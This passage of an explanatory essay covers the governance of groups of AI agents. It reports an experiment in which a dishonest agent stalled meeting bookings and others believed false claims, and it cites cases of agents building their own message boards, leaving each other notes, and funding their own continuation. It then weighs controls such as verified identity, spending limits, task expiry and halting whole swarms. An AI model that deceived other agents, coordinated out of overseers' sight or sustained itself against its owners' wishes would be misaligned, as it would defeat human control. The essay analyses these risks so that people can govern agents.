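Chugh and colleagues tried two changes. The first let each agent keep all its conversations in one context, and the second added a group chat in which everyone received messages in the same order. The table shows the results for five assistants, with ten runs for each combination.

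| Set-up | Booked, all GPT-5.4 | Messages | Booked, professor's agent on Claude Opus 4.8 | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 30% | 242 | 0% | 111 |
| One context per agent | 50% | 237 | 80% | 185 |
| Group chat | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

With seven assistants, using a single context raised the Claude professor's success rate from 0% to 90%, but it also led that agent to send students updates about meetings that did not concern them, which is a privacy problem. The group chat greatly reduced the number of messages but did not reliably lead to more bookings. Agents began replying before they had read the latest message, and they talked over each other. One professor's agent kept waiting for information that students had already sent.

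When one dishonest agent kept making excuses, the others booked a meeting in at most half the runs. Agents running on GPT-5.4 believed every false claim that another commitment had been cancelled. When the professor's agent ran on Claude, such claims succeeded in 20% to 30% of runs.

The paper's "social harness" is a set of five services that would sit between agents: verified identities, orderly message delivery with turn-taking, checks on incoming messages, agreed rules for each kind of task, and institutions that deal with offenders. Task rules could require messages to stop once everyone has confirmed, which should end the thank-you loops. They could also set the minimum number of people for a meeting, so that one agent could not delay it forever.

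Chugh and colleagues did not test this harness. Their experiment shows that better communication helps honest agents, but not that the checks would stop dishonest ones. They also leave open how much time the harness would add. Making agents take turns slows them down, and checking each message with a model takes time. A scheduling group that sends ten messages can tolerate these delays far more easily than one that sends 242.

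### Five measures compared

It helps to ask what each of the many proposed rules would take away from a group of agents that was slipping out of people's control.

| Measure | Condition it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity for agents | Nobody knows whose agent this is | Agents with known owners can still coordinate |
| A named principal who is liable | Nobody has to pay for harm | Harm to which each principal contributed only a little |
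| Spending limits | Agents can buy their own continuation | Coordination that costs almost nothing |
| Expiry dates for tasks | Work outlasts anyone's wish for it | Renewals that people approve out of habit |
| Power to halt a whole group | The others carry on when one agent stops | Agents beyond the reach of whoever gives the order |

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that each agent, and any agent it creates, have a digital identity tied to a verified legal owner before it can trade. This would prevent an expelled agent from returning under a new name. It might also make coordination easier. OpenAI's agents invented signatures to determine which messages to trust, and agents that don't know each other would have more reason to work together if their identities were verified.

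Knowing who owns the agents does not settle who should pay. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, discuss the problem that the law deals with individuals and organisations, not swarms of AI agents. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin interviews, has argued that a company or a state is best understood as an agent with its own goals. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends applying this idea to AI, so that courts could hold a coordinated group of agents liable as they do a corporation.

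That would help the care home resident who reacted to latex gloves, since nobody would have to prove which of the six companies was at fault. But unlike a corporation, a group of agents that met for one sale has no assets, so the companies would have to pay into a fund or buy insurance beforehand. Some would pay for agents they had not chosen to deal with, which is unfair but would give them a reason to choose more carefully.

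Spending limits directly constrain groups that could keep themselves running. With a limit of $10 a day, the earlier agent that earned $12 and cost $10 to run could pay for its own server but not for a $100 successor. The limit must also cover the group, because ten agents with $10 each could pool a day's money and buy the successor. Spending limits would do little about free message boards like those OpenAI's agents built.

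Expiry dates are easy to add, but the right length is hard to choose. Of the museum's ten tasks, a one-year limit would have stopped the humidity checks, which the building manager still wanted after 16 months, but left the forgotten visitor forecasts running. A three-month limit would have caught the forecasts, but it would have required asking three members of staff whether they still wanted their tasks. The director would probably have said no, and the shop's staff would then have discovered that they depended on the forecasts. Three questions a quarter are manageable, but three hundred would encourage the same careless approval that users already give to agents' requests.

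Halting a group of agents must also stop the tasks they have delegated. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for tracking every delegated task. It also calls for a safe way to restart, because an unnecessary halt can do damage too. For example, a halt might interrupt a hospital's agents halfway through moving patients' appointments.

### What OpenAI changed in autumn 2026

OpenAI has since built a system for stopping whole groups of its own agents. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails.

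In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 agents, 35 seconds would allow about 194 more consequential actions. One or two of these would be irreversible, compared with about 160 irreversible actions in an hour. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. OpenAI's agents started their new message board on July 8, and the alert that led the company to stop the tests came 11 days later, a delay that a faster switch would have done little to shorten.

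OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for models during research, use by staff and public release. Models in training no longer have live internet access. This restriction would have made it much harder for agents to reach Hugging Face or the German wiki, but it would not have prevented the first message board, which agents built in an internal software store. Isolation therefore also has to cover the places agents share inside a company.

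In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and during this stage OpenAI's agents had picked up the habit of leaving each other notes. Ideally, the documents would be "safety cases", detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

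All this applies to one company, but Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* warns that a swarm could combine models from different developers and spread across dozens of cloud providers, making it extremely hard to dismantle. To stop it, those providers would all have to recognise the same order, perhaps across several countries, and no arrangement for this exists.

### Cost, escape and lost benefits

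Following rules costs money, so agents that comply may lose customers to those that do not. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, and that the safest agents could therefore be the first to go out of business. It proposes a safety certificate for which customers would pay extra. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes separating powers within agent economies, also calls for certification that does not penalise those who comply.

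A certificate works best when a bad agent would harm the buyer. A hotel guest will pay a little more to avoid losing a booking, but has less reason to pay to protect the cleaners' wages. Preventing harm to outsiders requires a law or a charge on risky behaviour, so that everyone bears the cost.

Agents might also leave for places without rules. Moltbook had almost no rules that worked, and *Agents of Chaos* reports that 2.6 million agents registered there in its first weeks, though far fewer ever posted and most soon stopped. But enforcement does not always drive people away. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises experiments in which people chose to move to groups that could punish free riders, and in which punishment sustained cooperation. Enforcement can also attract buyers to a market by ensuring that they get what they paid for.

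That reply fails for agents whose business depends on cheating, and for people who want no rules at all. *Hyperdimensional* reports meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. But such agents would still need someone to trade with, and governments could forbid companies to deal with unregistered agents, an option *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions. If large countries adopted similar rules, this would cut unregulated markets off from most of the world's customers, though it would not close all of them.

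Strict rules could also prevent coordination that people want. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) would outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. But Davenport's own example is a swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used a few weeks earlier to solve a long-standing mathematics problem. A limit of ten would have prohibited that swarm, even though OpenAI had chosen the problem and could check the answer.

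The limit would also miss the groups that are hardest to govern. If a hundred people each sent nine agents to the same market, every person would be obeying the law, but 900 agents would still be dealing with one another. Spending limits, expiry dates and a way to halt the group would allow more useful work. A mathematics project could have a large budget that expired after a month, and agents that bought household goods could have a small budget that their owner renewed.

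Whoever runs these controls gains power over everyone's agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the system and turn it against its purpose. Decentralising it would reduce that danger but make it harder to halt a group of agents quickly. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. One body would then register agents and another would halt them, and someone harmed by a deal between two platforms' agents could appeal to an authority that neither platform controls.
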